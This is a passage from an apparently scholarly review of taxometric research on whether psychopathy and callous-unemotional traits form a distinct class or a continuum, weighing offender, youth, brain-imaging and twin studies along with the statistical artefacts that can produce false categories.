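Skilling, Harris and colleagues (2002), in *Identifying Persistently Antisocial Offenders Using the Hare Psychopathy Checklist*, extended the claim to antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis based largely on a history of rule-breaking. They found that PCL-R scores were strongly associated with the criteria for the disorder in 74 male offenders, and again in 684. In the larger sample, MAMBAC and MAXCOV also indicated a taxon in the items for the disorder. Because the PCL-R and the diagnostic criteria were closely associated and predicted violence about equally well, the researchers concluded that the same natural class probably underlay both.

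This fourth study adds less evidence than one with new participants would, because most of its participants were also in the 1994 study. It is also doubtful that the two classes are the same. Marcus, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2006), in *Is antisocial personality disorder continuous or categorical?*, found a correlation of 0.63 between the disorder and the PCL-R in their sample of prisoners and drug-treatment patients, so the two measures shared only about 40 per cent of their variance (0.63² ≈ 0.40). They compared this to the relationship between anxiety and depression, and noted that most prisoners with the disorder do not meet the PCL-R criteria for psychopathy.

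Vasey, Kotov and colleagues (2005), in *The latent structure of psychopathy in youth*, agreed that the earlier taxon was probably not psychopathy. They thought it was a broader class of people whose antisocial behaviour persists through life, and that it might contain a smaller class of psychopaths. They looked for this smaller class with parent and youth versions of the Antisocial Process Screening Device, a questionnaire that asks about callousness as well as conduct. In one sample of 386 children and adolescents, MAXEIG indicated a taxon of about 8 per cent and L-Mode one of about 4 per cent. Vasey and colleagues concluded that there were two taxa, a broad antisocial one and a rarer one whose size fitted the expected prevalence of psychopathy. Of the four studies, only this one reported a class that might be marked by callousness, so the quality of its evidence matters most for deciding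 whether people differ in kind, rather than degree, in their concern for others.

### How a continuum could produce these results

Hare's checklist is meant for use with an interview. Guay and colleagues explain that files often lack the information needed to score the Factor 1 items but describe striking antisocial acts at length. When information is missing, raters tend to infer the score from related items. Suppose one man's file describes several assaults, another's describes none, and neither contains much about whether the man is impulsive. A rater who infers the missing score may give the first man a 2 and the second a 0, when both would have scored 1 in an interview. Repeated over many items and files, this pushes people of middling severity towards the two ends. The items then covary less within the supposed classes and more across the whole sample, as they would in a mixture of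 two classes.

The same weakness makes the negative result for Factor 1 harder to interpret. If the files contained little about remorse or empathy, the 1994 study could have missed a real class of callous people. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence against such a class.

Another objection concerns yes-or-no scoring. The checklist allows three values for each item, but Marcus and colleagues report that the offender studies reduced them to two, and Skilling, Quinsey and Craig also split their items in this way. The spread of a two-valued item depends on how many people have the trait. If a proportion p of a group scores "yes", the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For two such items with the same p and a correlation of r,

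covariance = r·p(1 − p).

Take a continuous trait, and suppose that r is 0.3 in every slice of a MAXCOV analysis. As the slices move from mild to severe cases, p rises:

- p = 0.1: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
- p = 0.5: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075
- p = 0.9: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027

The curve peaks in the middle even though there are no classes. If the items describe rare acts, such as serious offences among schoolboys, p may approach one half only in the highest slices, and the curve will rise at the far right as it would for a small taxon. This is a serious problem for the 2001 study, whose sample was otherwise good.

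Pooling is a problem in Vasey and colleagues' sample, which combined 283 pupils from middle schools, 43 boys referred for severe emotional, behavioural or learning problems, and 60 juvenile offenders. More than a quarter of the sample came from sources likely to contain extreme cases. The taxon was estimated at 8 or 4 per cent of the sample, which would be only about 31 or 15 members. Both figures are smaller than the number of offenders added and well below the 50 members that Ruscio and Wang recommend. The 1994 sample was also a mixture, assembled partly by matching. Guay and colleagues fault the 1994 study for neither repeating the analysis within each source nor checking where the taxon's supposed members came from.

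Vasey and colleagues had added the clinical cases because they thought the proportion of psychopathic children in the schoolboy study might have been too low to reveal a class. But this kind of mixing produced a false category in Toffalini and colleagues' simulation. A safer way to raise the proportion is to study a single population in which severe cases are common. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* did this with delinquent boys and found a continuum.

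The studies of offenders could also have found a real category and mistaken it for psychopathy. Guay and colleagues describe the participants in the 1994 study as mentally disordered people whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. Marcus and colleagues suggest that a sample with so many mentally ill people may have contained a taxon of schizotypy, the condition that Meehl designed the method to study. Nobody appears to have shown that this happened. The antisocial items would have had to separate people with schizotypy from the other offenders, which is possible but far from obvious.

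Raters' expectations may also make a continuum look like a category. *Instructional set and the structure of responses to rating scales* (McGrath, Neubauer and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that Beauchaine and Waters published in 2003. College students all rated the same essays by 75 applicants to graduate school. Beauchaine and Waters told some of the students that the applicants had later done either very well or very badly, and told others that the applicants covered the full range of performance. Taxometric analysis found a category in the first group's ratings and a continuum in the second's. A rater who believes that psychopaths are a distinct type might likewise decide early whether a man is one, and score the remaining items to match.

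McGrath and colleagues doubted that raters' expectations make a trait look categorical in ordinary use. They asked 608 students to describe themselves and someone they knew well on five questionnaires about self-esteem and similar traits. Half read that most people score either very high or very low, and half read that scores vary widely. Both groups' answers indicated a continuum. This result may differ from Beauchaine and Waters's because the students had known the other person for more than nine years on average, or because Beauchaine and Waters had offered a cash prize for accurate prediction.

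Scoring hundreds of strangers from files is more like the essay experiment than like describing a friend, although the file raters presumably had no prize to win. The only evidence that expectations affected the 1994 ratings is indirect. Marcus and colleagues note that the correlations between individual items and the total score were considerably higher than those in the checklist's manual. This would happen if raters formed an overall judgment of each person before scoring the items. But raters who filled gaps in the files by inference could produce the same correlations without believing in types.

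None of the four studies used simulated comparison data. This omission makes a pseudo-taxon much harder to recognise, though it can't create one. According to Guay and colleagues, the covariances in the 1994 MAXCOV curves were low and covered a narrow range, so the peak depended on how the graph was drawn. The same curve looks flat if the vertical axis covers a wider range. The software for generating comparison data did not yet exist when Harris, Rice and Quinsey did their study, but their result is less secure without such data.

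Estimates of each offender's probability of belonging to the taxon could not show that there were two classes. These estimates tend to cluster near 0 and 1 when there are two classes, but they can also do so on a continuum, especially when there are many items. For example, if the odds of membership start out even, and each "yes" on a 20-item scale doubles them while each "no" halves them, someone with 12 "yes" answers has odds of 2¹² to 2⁸, or 16 to 1, and a probability of 94 per cent. Someone with 8 has a probability of 6 per cent. These two people are near the middle of the scale and only four answers apart, but they would look like clear members of opposite classes.

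Not all of these objections apply to every study, and most are reasons the results could be wrong rather than proof that they are. The evidence against the 1994 taxon is stronger, because *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* (2006) used the same combination of checklist items in a new sample and found no taxon.

### A new taxon in sexual behaviour

Harris, Rice and colleagues (2007) continued to argue for a category, using new data, in *Coercive and precocious sexuality as a fundamental aspect of psychopathy*. They returned to the evolutionary theory and reasoned that if psychopathy evolved because it helped men to reproduce, psychopaths should have sex early, often and by coercion. In 512 sex offenders, five variables describing such behaviour formed a separate factor that correlated with the two traditional factors of the PCL-R. Taxometric analyses indicated a natural discontinuity in this new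 factor. Harris and colleagues took this as support for the view that psychopathy is a viable alternative way of life and not a pathology. As in 1994, however, the boundary was in what the men had done and how early they had started.

Walters, Marcus and colleagues tried to replicate the result in 503 sex offenders (*In search of the psychopathic sexuality taxon*, 2011), using the PCL-R and five items on early and coercive sex. Several members of this team had already published evidence for a continuum, so both teams had a position to defend. When they reduced the indicators to two values and ran the form of MAXCOV that Harris and colleagues had used, the results ranged from ambiguous to dimensional. With fuller scales, which correlated better and were more valid, MAXCOV clearly indicated a continuum. MAMBAC and L-Mode did so with either kind of scoring. Walters and colleagues suggested that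 the 2007 taxon may have been only random fluctuation in weak indicators.

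## Studies that found a continuum, and the objections to them

Guay and colleagues designed their 2007 study to avoid the weaknesses of the four that had reported a taxon. They pooled PCL-R ratings of 5,408 male prisoners from 15 samples in Canada and the United States, then dropped 543 men with incomplete ratings, leaving 4,865. Raters had interviewed each man as well as read his file, so they had much less need to infer his remorse or empathy from his record of assaults. The samples ranged from men serving short sentences in a provincial prison to patients in a forensic psychiatric institution. The largest was a representative sample of 1,640 men admitted to a Canadian federal reception centre. Every man in the study was a prisoner, so the data did not mix offenders with ordinary people. The supposed class of psychopaths was easily large enough to test, since 927 men, or 19 per cent, scored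 30 or more.

Guay and colleagues added up the items in each facet and ran MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode on the four facet scores. None of the MAMBAC or MAXEIG curves had the peak that a taxon should produce. The CCFI was 0.272 for MAMBAC and 0.265 for MAXEIG, so the real curves were about 2.7 times as far from the artificial category as from the artificial continuum. The estimates of the taxon's size also suggest a continuum. They averaged 54 per cent of the prisoners with MAMBAC and 66 per cent with MAXEIG, although only 19 per cent had reached the cutoff. The artificial continuum gave similar estimates (54 and 62 per cent), whereas the artificial category gave 65 and 43 per cent.

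### Callousness and conduct tested separately

A class might exist in only one component of psychopathy, as the 1994 study had suggested, and analysing all four together could miss it. Guay and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the individual items of each facet and each broader factor. The table gives the CCFIs for the full sample, with the average of the two procedures in the last column.

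| Indicators | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four facet scores | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Interpersonal items | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Affective items | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Lifestyle items | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Antisocial items | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| All Factor 1 items | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All Factor 2 items | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The affective and interpersonal items gave the clearest evidence of a continuum, and the affective items bear most directly on concern for others. The antisocial items gave the least clear evidence, with an average inside the usual ambiguous zone of 0.45 to 0.55. Harris, Rice and Quinsey had found their taxon in this kind of content. An ambiguous value does not confirm their result, but it makes the case for a continuum weaker for a history of rule-breaking than for callousness.

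Guay and colleagues then repeated every analysis in six overlapping subsamples, divided by security level, by ethnicity and by whether the men came from the representative federal sample. For the four facet scores, all 12 CCFIs favoured the continuum, with values from 0.28 to 0.46. They conclude that the other sets of indicators were also consistent with a continuum in the subsamples, but this overstates the support from the Factor 1 items. Six of the 12 values for those items were above 0.50, and the highest was 0.61. When the values from the two procedures are averaged within each subsample, only two of the six averages clearly favour the continuum. Three are ambiguous, and one is just over the 0.55 threshold for a category.

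These results are probably not signs of a hidden class. A class of callous manipulators should raise scores on both the affective and the interpersonal items, yet each of those facets, analysed alone, had an average CCFI below 0.45 in all six subsamples. The more likely causes are noise and coarse measurement. Each item has only three possible values, and the Factor 1 score was less reliable than the Factor 2 score (0.75 against 0.85 for a single rating). Some subsamples were also small. The maximum-security group combined two samples but had only 232 men, fewer than the recommended minimum of 300. Toffalini and colleagues also showed that a true continuum can produce an average CCFI of up to about 0.58. Still, the full sample and the affective facet provide this study's stronger evidence about callousness, because the results for Factor 1 as a whole are not firm.

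The study is also a weaker test for a very rare class. Guay and colleagues modelled their artificial class on all 927 high scorers. If the real class were only 2 per cent of prisoners, or about 97 men, the artificial one would be a poor model of it, and the real curves might resemble the continuum only for that reason.

Guay and colleagues also consider what kind of continuum psychopathy might be, which a low CCFI leaves open. High scorers may have an extreme combination of ordinary personality traits. They cite work by the psychologist Donald Lynam that describes psychopathy using the five-factor model, which sums up personality in five broad traits. In this description, psychopaths are low on every aspect of agreeableness, and also on dutifulness, deliberation and self-discipline. Within neuroticism, they are low on anxiety and self-consciousness but high on impulsivity and angry hostility.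 So psychopathy could be continuous even if people can't all be placed on a single line.

### Other measures and other people

Even a large study could miss a real category if it relied on one checklist that obscured it. Other researchers have used different questionnaires and kinds of raters, and have studied women and children as well as men.

Some of these studies retested earlier results. *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, which failed to reproduce the 1994 taxon, studied 876 men who were either prisoners or patients in court-ordered drug treatment. Besides the items from 1994, it analysed the four facets and the eight items that correlated most strongly with the total score. A class should have been easiest to detect in those eight items, but there was no sign of one. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* retested the result of Vasey and colleagues, using the self-report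 version of the same questionnaire with 489 delinquent boys and a youth version of Hare's checklist with 757. Every analysis in that study indicated a continuum.

Other studies relied on self-reports. Marcus, John and Edens (2004), in *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, gave 309 jail and prison inmates the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that covers personality more than crime. None of their three procedures indicated a taxon. In another study, 1,972 men and women in federal prisons completed Levenson's Self-Report Psychopathy scale, and none of the four procedures used indicated a taxon either.

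Self-reports are a less demanding test of the continuum than they seem. Guay and colleagues note that some people present themselves well on every question, while others complain or exaggerate throughout. These habits make the scales correlate within each class, which can hide a real boundary between the classes. The objection applies much less to studies in which raters did the scoring. In one of these, *A taxometric analysis of the Psychopathy Checklist*, Walters, Gray and colleagues (2007) used a shorter screening version of the checklist with 2,250 men and women and again found a continuum. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone, because raters and self-reports tend to go wrong in different ways.

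Guay and colleagues describe an earlier study, a 2003 conference poster by Guay and Knight, that analysed self-reports from 330 sex offenders, 155 other criminals and 93 people from the community. Combining groups in this way tends to create a false category, yet MAMBAC, MAXCOV and MAXEIG all indicated a continuum. However, self-report bias could have pushed the results towards a continuum, so it is hard to say how much weight they deserve.

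All of these studies measured psychopathy as a whole, or several of its components together. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* provides the best evidence on callousness outside prison. In 2015, researchers surveyed 3,878 ninth-grade pupils (average age about 15) in their classrooms. The pupils filled in the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, rating how well statements about caring, guilt and showing emotion described them. The researchers grouped the answers into scales in four ways, to check that the result did not depend on one grouping, and calculated CCFI profiles for all the pupils together and for boys and girls separately.

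The average values were between 0.29 and 0.32 for the whole sample, between 0.31 and 0.38 for boys, and between 0.25 and 0.36 for girls. With this method, any value below 0.50 favours a continuum.

The indicators were weaker than the researchers' description suggests. The provisional taxon consisted of 313 pupils (8.1 per cent) who strongly endorsed at least two of four key statements. The researchers write that most of the differences between this group and the rest exceeded the required 1.25 standard deviations. But the average differences in the full sample were only 1.16 to 1.24, depending on how the items were grouped, and the differences on some individual scales were as low as 0.78. The results for girls are more persuasive because their average differences were 1.31 to 1.37 and all four profiles still favoured the continuum, although the provisional group contained only 108 girls.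 An analysis of 979 Dutch children and adolescents also found callous-unemotional traits to be continuous, but its published account omits most of the information needed to judge how good its indicators were.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues (2004) | 309 jail and prison inmates | Psychopathic Personality Inventory | Themselves |
| *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* | 876 male prisoners and drug-treatment patients | PCL-R | Raters |
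| Guay and colleagues | 4,865 male prisoners | PCL-R | Raters |
| *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* | 757 delinquent boys | Psychopathy Checklist: Youth Version | Raters |
| The same study | 489 delinquent boys | Antisocial Process Screening Device | Themselves |
| Walters and colleagues (2007) | 2,250 men and women | Psychopathy Checklist: Screening Version | Raters |
| Levenson scale study | 1,972 men and women in federal prisons | Levenson's Self-Report Psychopathy scale | Themselves |
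| *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* | 3,878 school pupils | Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits | Themselves |

These studies are not fully independent, because the same few researchers worked on several of them and all used the same family of procedures. Research on antisocial personality disorder provides a small check on the second problem. Marcus, Ruscio and Lilienfeld ran taxometric procedures on data that other researchers had already analyzed with latent class analysis, and both methods indicated a continuum. Their agreement is some evidence for a continuum, since latent class analysis is prone to finding classes.

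### The record across psychology

The results on psychopathy fit a pattern in research on personality and mental disorder generally. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 177 articles with 311 findings and more than half a million participants. The original researchers had reported a category in 38.9 per cent of the findings. But such results were much less common in newer and better studies, and after adjusting for these differences the reviewers estimated the true rate at about 14 per cent.

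Eight years later, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 CCFI findings in a meta-analysis. Of these, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a category and 24 were ambiguous. The ratio of five to one in the paper's summary counts the ambiguous findings as favouring a continuum; without them it is about 4.5 to one. Among 185 findings from studies that had not used the CCFI, 107 (58 per cent) favoured a category.

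The meta-analysis groups psychopathy with the other personality disorders, except schizotypy. The results for this group were among the clearest in the review. Only one of its 35 CCFI findings favoured a category, and that one concerned antisocial personality disorder. The estimated average CCFI was 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.36). In studies of the same group that did not use the CCFI, five of the eight findings favoured a category. This contrast suggests that the early reports of a psychopathy taxon were part of a wider problem with judging curves by eye.

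The index sometimes indicates a category in real data, which helps answer the objection that it is biased towards continua whatever the data. The simulations described earlier also help answer it. The index has repeatedly indicated a category for biological sex, where almost everyone would expect one. Haslam and colleagues also list six psychological conditions that are plausible categories, because for each, at least two research groups found a category and most of the evidence agreed: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Intermittent explosive disorder is the closest of these to psychopathy, but it consists of angry outbursts and has little to do with callousness.

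Even these candidates are tentative. Most have only one replication, and the results for paedophilia were split four to three. The case for autism has since weakened, given what Toffalini and colleagues found about samples that mix diagnosed and undiagnosed people.

The two reviews disagree somewhat on that last point. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable difference in CCFI between samples that combined two sources and samples that did not. Both reviews may be right, because Haslam and colleagues counted any sample assembled from two groups. Adding a large group of extreme cases would distort the result, but combining two groups of students would not. The disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about dismissing a categorical result, such as Vasey and colleagues', only because the sample was mixed.

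### Indicators closer to the brain

The most basic objection to all this research, which Guay and colleagues raise themselves, is that questionnaires and checklists may fail to detect a category even if one exists. The PCL-R mostly records how a person has behaved towards other people, and behaviour depends on much besides any underlying fault in the brain. Upbringing, intelligence, money and luck all affect whether a callous boy becomes a prisoner or a surgeon. A sharp difference in the brain could therefore produce scores that vary gradually.

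An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that psychopaths and other people differ by 3 standard deviations in how strongly they respond to a frightened face, which would be an enormous gap. Suppose also that a rater's score reflects this response plus a mass of unrelated influences, whose standard deviation is three times as large. The gap between the groups on the rater's score is then

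3 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.95 standard deviations.

This is below the 1.25 that taxometric procedures need, so a researcher with these ratings could easily miss a real category.

Guay and colleagues suggest using indicators with a shorter causal path from the brain, such as the laboratory tests of punishment learning and startle mentioned earlier. Researchers have since tried a variant of this idea with brain scans, analysing grey matter concentration in 254 adult male prisoners and grey matter volume in 191 imprisoned adolescents. They looked at structures in and around the limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion. MAMBAC, MAXCOV and L-Mode indicated a continuum in both groups, whether the brain measures were analysed alone or together with checklist scores.

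This result rules out the simplest form of the objection, in which brain measurements would show a clear gap, but not the whole objection. Both samples were smaller than the recommended 300. More importantly, the amount of tissue in a region may be a weak indicator of psychopathy even though it is measured in the brain itself, because a region can have a normal amount of tissue and still work abnormally, and the amount varies for many reasons unrelated to psychopathy. If a class of psychopaths differed from other prisoners by only half a standard deviation in the size of each region, the curves would look flat.

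It is also hard to say in advance which brain differences would mark psychopaths as a distinct class. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* cites several studies that found less tissue in the frontal cortex and limbic regions of psychopathic offenders. But *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population*, a comparison of systematic reviews, lists four studies that linked higher Factor 2 scores to more grey matter across much of the prefrontal cortex, and five that linked them to more in the striatum, a region involved in reward. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits, so these findings need not contradict a loss of tissue linked to callousness.

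The same comparison concludes that the brain correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population differ "by kind, not by degree". The underlying studies correlated the amount of grey matter with scores that ran from low to high. Such a correlation can be explained without a separate class of people, so the difference isn't direct evidence for a category. It could mean that the impulsivity measured by Factor 2, which includes a criminal history, is a different trait from the impulsivity measured in ordinary volunteers, and people may vary continuously on both. The finding also concerns only impulsivity, so it leaves open whether callousness has the same brain correlates in prisoners and in everyone else.

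So the laboratory tasks remain the better test. A taxometric study would need to give several of them to at least 300 people, and each task would have to separate the supposed psychopaths from the rest far more sharply than a typical laboratory measure does. Until someone collects such data, the evidence for a continuum applies only to behaviour, self-description and brain structure.

### Subtypes that might hide a category

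If primary and secondary psychopaths are distinct types, a mixture of the two might conceal a boundary around either. Guay and colleagues regard a 2004 study by Hicks and colleagues as the best evidence for such types. Hicks and colleagues grouped prisoners with high PCL-R scores by their answers to a personality questionnaire and found that two groups fit the data best. The "stable" psychopaths reacted little to stress, felt little closeness to others, took risks readily and were socially dominant. The "aggressive" ones had strong negative emotions, poor self-control and high aggression. The stable group resembles Cleckley's patients and the clinicians' primary psychopath.

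How could two types hide a category? Suppose that 10 per cent of a sample are primary psychopaths, who score 2 standard deviations above everyone else on callousness but no higher on impulsivity. Another 10 per cent are secondary psychopaths, for whom the reverse is true. If we count everyone else's average as zero, the sample's average is 0.2 on each trait. Nobody belongs to both types, so the types' contribution to the covariance between callousness and impulsivity is

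0 − 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04.

The studies found almost no evidence of two real classes, and the little they found has the opposite sign from what two classes would produce. But an analysis that combined callousness with impulsivity could miss both classes.

An analysis of callousness alone would avoid this problem, because only the primary psychopaths stand out on it and the secondary ones become part of the complement. Two separate indicators of callousness would have the usual mixture term for a class of that size, 0.36. The separate results for the affective facet, with average CCFIs of 0.21 in the full sample and no more than 0.42 in any subsample, therefore count against a class of primary psychopaths who differ sharply from other prisoners in callousness.

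The argument is weaker if the two types look equally callous to a rater. Everyone in Hicks and colleagues' study had a high PCL-R total, and Guay and colleagues note that the two types do not correspond neatly to the checklist's two factors. A man who never felt much for anyone and a man whose anger overrides his sympathy may both get a 2 for lack of empathy. Raters would then give a true class of unfeeling people the same scores as some other people, and the boundary would be hard to find by analyzing the ratings. The distinction also matters for prosocial motivation, because absent concern and concern overridden by anger need very different explanations.

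Guay and colleagues propose a direct test. Researchers could use an anxiety questionnaire or the personality profiles from the 2004 study to identify one subtype, remove it from the sample and run the taxometric analysis on everyone left. They could then put that subtype back and repeat the analysis without the other. This would require some care, because removing people according to their scores also changes the distribution and could create a gap that was not there before.

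The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the subtypes are real. Like latent class analysis, a clustering program can divide a continuum into groups, so two well-fitting clusters do not establish two kinds of psychopath. *Psychopathy Subgroups* notes that earlier studies disagree about the number and nature of the subtypes, and investigates whether how researchers choose their samples is one reason. Studying only people above a cutoff may produce different groups than studying everyone. Stable subtypes would appear in about the same form whichever method researchers used, but so far they have not.

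### What prison samples leave out

Most of the large studies took place in prisons. A critic could say that they compare very antisocial people with fairly antisocial people, and that the real boundary lies between both groups and the general public. If so, nearly all the prisoners would be on the same side of it, and no analysis of prisoners would reveal it.

For psychopathy in the usual sense, however, prisons are a good place to look. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* gives its prevalence as about 1 per cent in the general population and 20 per cent among prisoners. Take a class that is 2 standard deviations above everyone else on two indicators. Its contribution to the covariance across the whole sample would be

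- general population: 0.01 × 0.99 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.04
- prison: 0.20 × 0.80 × 2 × 2 = 0.64

Leaving out most of the general population therefore makes this class sixteen times as common in the sample. Four out of five prisoners are not psychopaths, so there are still plenty below the boundary to compare it with.

The objection is stronger if the class is much broader. If 95 per cent of prisoners belonged to it, the same calculation would give only 0.19. But such a class would be very different from what anyone means by psychopathy. The men Guay and colleagues studied had an average PCL-R score of 21.9, with a standard deviation of 7.9. If the scores were roughly normal, only about 5 per cent of the men scored below 9, so the class would have to include prisoners with scores of 10 or 12 out of 40. It might be a class of people who persistently break rules, as Vasey and colleagues proposed for their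 larger taxon, and prison studies could not easily rule out such a class.

Samples from outside prison cover the missing range. The German pupils were a representative school sample, and their callous-unemotional traits looked continuous across the full range. A Brazilian study that combined several psychopathy questionnaires in a sample from outside the criminal justice system also found a continuum. In the wider literature on mental disorders, Haslam and colleagues compared clinical samples, in which severe cases are common, with community samples, in which they are rare. The average CCFIs were almost identical, at 0.401 and 0.410. If researchers were missing categories because community samples contained too few severe cases, the clinical samples should have given higher values.

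School surveys have the opposite problem. If 1 per cent of the German pupils belonged to a class of psychopaths, the sample would have contained about 39 of them, too few for a reliable test. Some of the most callous teenagers may also have been absent or may not have answered honestly. Prison studies compensate for this if the class is as common among prisoners as psychopathy appears to be. But both kinds of study could miss a rare class of callous people who are careful enough to stay out of prison.

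## What a continuum of scores says about its causes

Even if callousness varies continuously among people, its causes may not. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* gives the usual rule of thumb that a continuum suggests many risk factors that add up and interact, while a category can result from one specific cause or from development splitting into separate paths. The rule has exceptions in both directions, which matter here because copying or injuring a mind alters the causes of callousness directly and the scores only as a result.

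### Small causes and thresholds

Suppose that 100 separate influences make people callous, some of them genes and others matters of upbringing or luck. Each has an even chance of being present in any one person, regardless of the others, and each adds one point to that person's score. The average score is then 50, and the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points.

The scores form a bell curve. About 96 per cent of people score between 40 and 60, and only about one in 570 reaches 65.

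A person with a score of 65 may be strikingly callous even though each influence on them is common. Each of the 100 influences is present in 65 per cent of people with that score and in 50 per cent of everyone. A researcher who compared the two groups to look for the cause of extreme callousness would find a hundred modest differences, none of which explains it alone.

Many small causes can also produce an all-or-nothing outcome. Geneticists describe such cases with the liability-threshold model. A person's liability is the sum of all the influences towards a condition. It varies continuously, but the condition appears only if it passes a threshold. Cleft palate is a textbook example. The two sides of the palate grow towards each other before birth, and many things affect how fast they grow, but they either meet in time or leave a gap.

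If the threshold is 2 standard deviations above the average liability, about 2.3 per cent of people have the condition. In a group whose average liability is one standard deviation higher, about 16 per cent do, so a moderate shift in a continuous quantity makes the condition about seven times as common.

A threshold in this sense would change the person who crossed it, whereas the PCL-R cutoff of 30 only determines who qualifies for a diagnosis. If crossing such a threshold greatly increased callousness, the people beyond it would form a taxon, and the studies of the affective facet count against that. They are much weaker evidence against a threshold that has only a small effect on callousness.

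### One large cause among a hundred small ones

Besides the 100 small causes, 2 per cent of people might carry a single large one, perhaps a mutation or an injury at birth. The table shows how many people out of 100,000 would fall in each range of scores without the large cause, if it raised the score by 1 standard deviation, and if it raised the score by 5. Scores are in standard deviations above the average of people without the large cause, and the counts are calculated as if the small causes produced an exact bell curve.

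| Score | No large cause | Effect of 1 | Effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 13,591 | 14,001 | 13,321 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,140 | 2,369 | 2,140 |
| 3 to 4 | 132 | 172 | 401 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 6 | 686 |
| 5 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 683 |
| 6 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 272 |

With an effect of 5 standard deviations, the numbers fall to 401 and then rise again because the carriers form a second cluster. A taxometric study with good indicators and enough carriers should detect that cluster. With an effect of 1, the numbers keep falling, a little more slowly than they would without the large cause. For a group this small, the curve has a second hump only if the effect exceeds about 3.9 standard deviations.

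The carriers would also be hard to detect with taxometric procedures, even though these do not depend on visible humps in the distribution of scores. If the carriers are 2% of the population and differ from other people by 1 standard deviation on each of two indicators, they add only 0.02 × 0.98 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.02 to the covariance between the indicators. A difference of 5 standard deviations on each would add 0.49.

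Even with the smaller effect, carriers make up 2 per cent of this population but about 26 per cent of those who score above 3, so about one in four of the most callous people would owe their position partly to a single discrete cause. The shape of the curve would not reveal that cause. A continuum of scores is therefore compatible with some discrete causes, as Guay and colleagues acknowledge. It is evidence against a discrete cause that has a very large effect and is common enough to show in the curve.

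### What twins reveal about the extreme group

Twin studies give more direct evidence about causes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if genes matter, identical twins should be more alike. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, analysed parents' ratings of callous-unemotional traits in 13,486 seven-year-olds from the Twins Early Development Study, a cohort born in England and Wales. The ratings correlated at 0.65 between identical twins and at 0.37 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability of 2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56, and the estimate from a fuller model was 0.59. Only 7 per cent of the variation came from the environment that twins share. The remaining 34 per cent came from experiences that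 differ between twins and from measurement error.

These figures describe the whole range of children, most of whom are not especially callous. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) focused on the most callous children in the same cohort. Teachers rated 3,687 twin pairs, and the researchers selected same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 or more standard deviations above the average for callous-unemotional traits. The resulting 459 pairs included 612 highly callous children.

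They then used DeFries–Fulker extremes analysis, which examines how far the other twin's score falls back towards the population average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the selected children average 2 standard deviations above the population, their identical twins 1.4, and their fraternal twins 0.8. The identical twins are then 70 per cent as far above the population average as the selected children, and the fraternal twins 40 per cent. The heritability of the group's extreme position is twice the difference between these percentages, 2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.60, or 60 per cent. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, which summarises the earlier research, gives the real figure as 67 per cent.

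Genes account for about as much of the extreme group's callousness as of the ordinary variation among children. We would expect this if the same causes operated throughout the range and the most callous children had more of them. If extreme callousness had separate causes, the two figures could easily have been far apart. The comparison is loose because teachers rated the children in one analysis and parents rated them in the other.

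Extremes analysis also cannot rule out a separate genetic cause. Suppose every child in the extreme group carries one rare dominant gene, inherited from a parent, that raises callousness by a large fixed amount. All of their identical twins carry it, and about half of their fraternal twins do, so the fraternal twins' average lies halfway between the extreme group's and the population's. A fully heritable trait with hundreds of small genetic causes would give the same average, but the fraternal twins' scores would be spread differently. With the rare gene, about half would be as callous as the selected child and the rest would be ordinary, whereas with many small genes most would be somewhere in between. Extremes analysis uses averages, so it gives the same result in both cases.

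The 2005 study also found that similar behaviour can have different causes. Among children with high levels of antisocial behaviour, 234 were also extreme in callous-unemotional traits and 210 were not. In the callous group, genetic influence on antisocial behaviour was extremely strong and the shared environment had no influence. In the other group, both had moderate influence. The researchers separated the two groups with a cutoff, so this difference does not show that there is a boundary between them.

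The same may be true of callousness itself. Researchers have proposed a distinction like Mealey's among callous children, in which the "secondary" cases are highly anxious and owe their callousness more to adversity than to genes. Tomlinson and colleagues tested part of this idea in 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11 from poorer neighbourhoods, then in the much larger British cohort. In both samples, experiences that differ between twins had more influence on callousness when children were more anxious. In the British sample, genes also had less influence in more anxious children.

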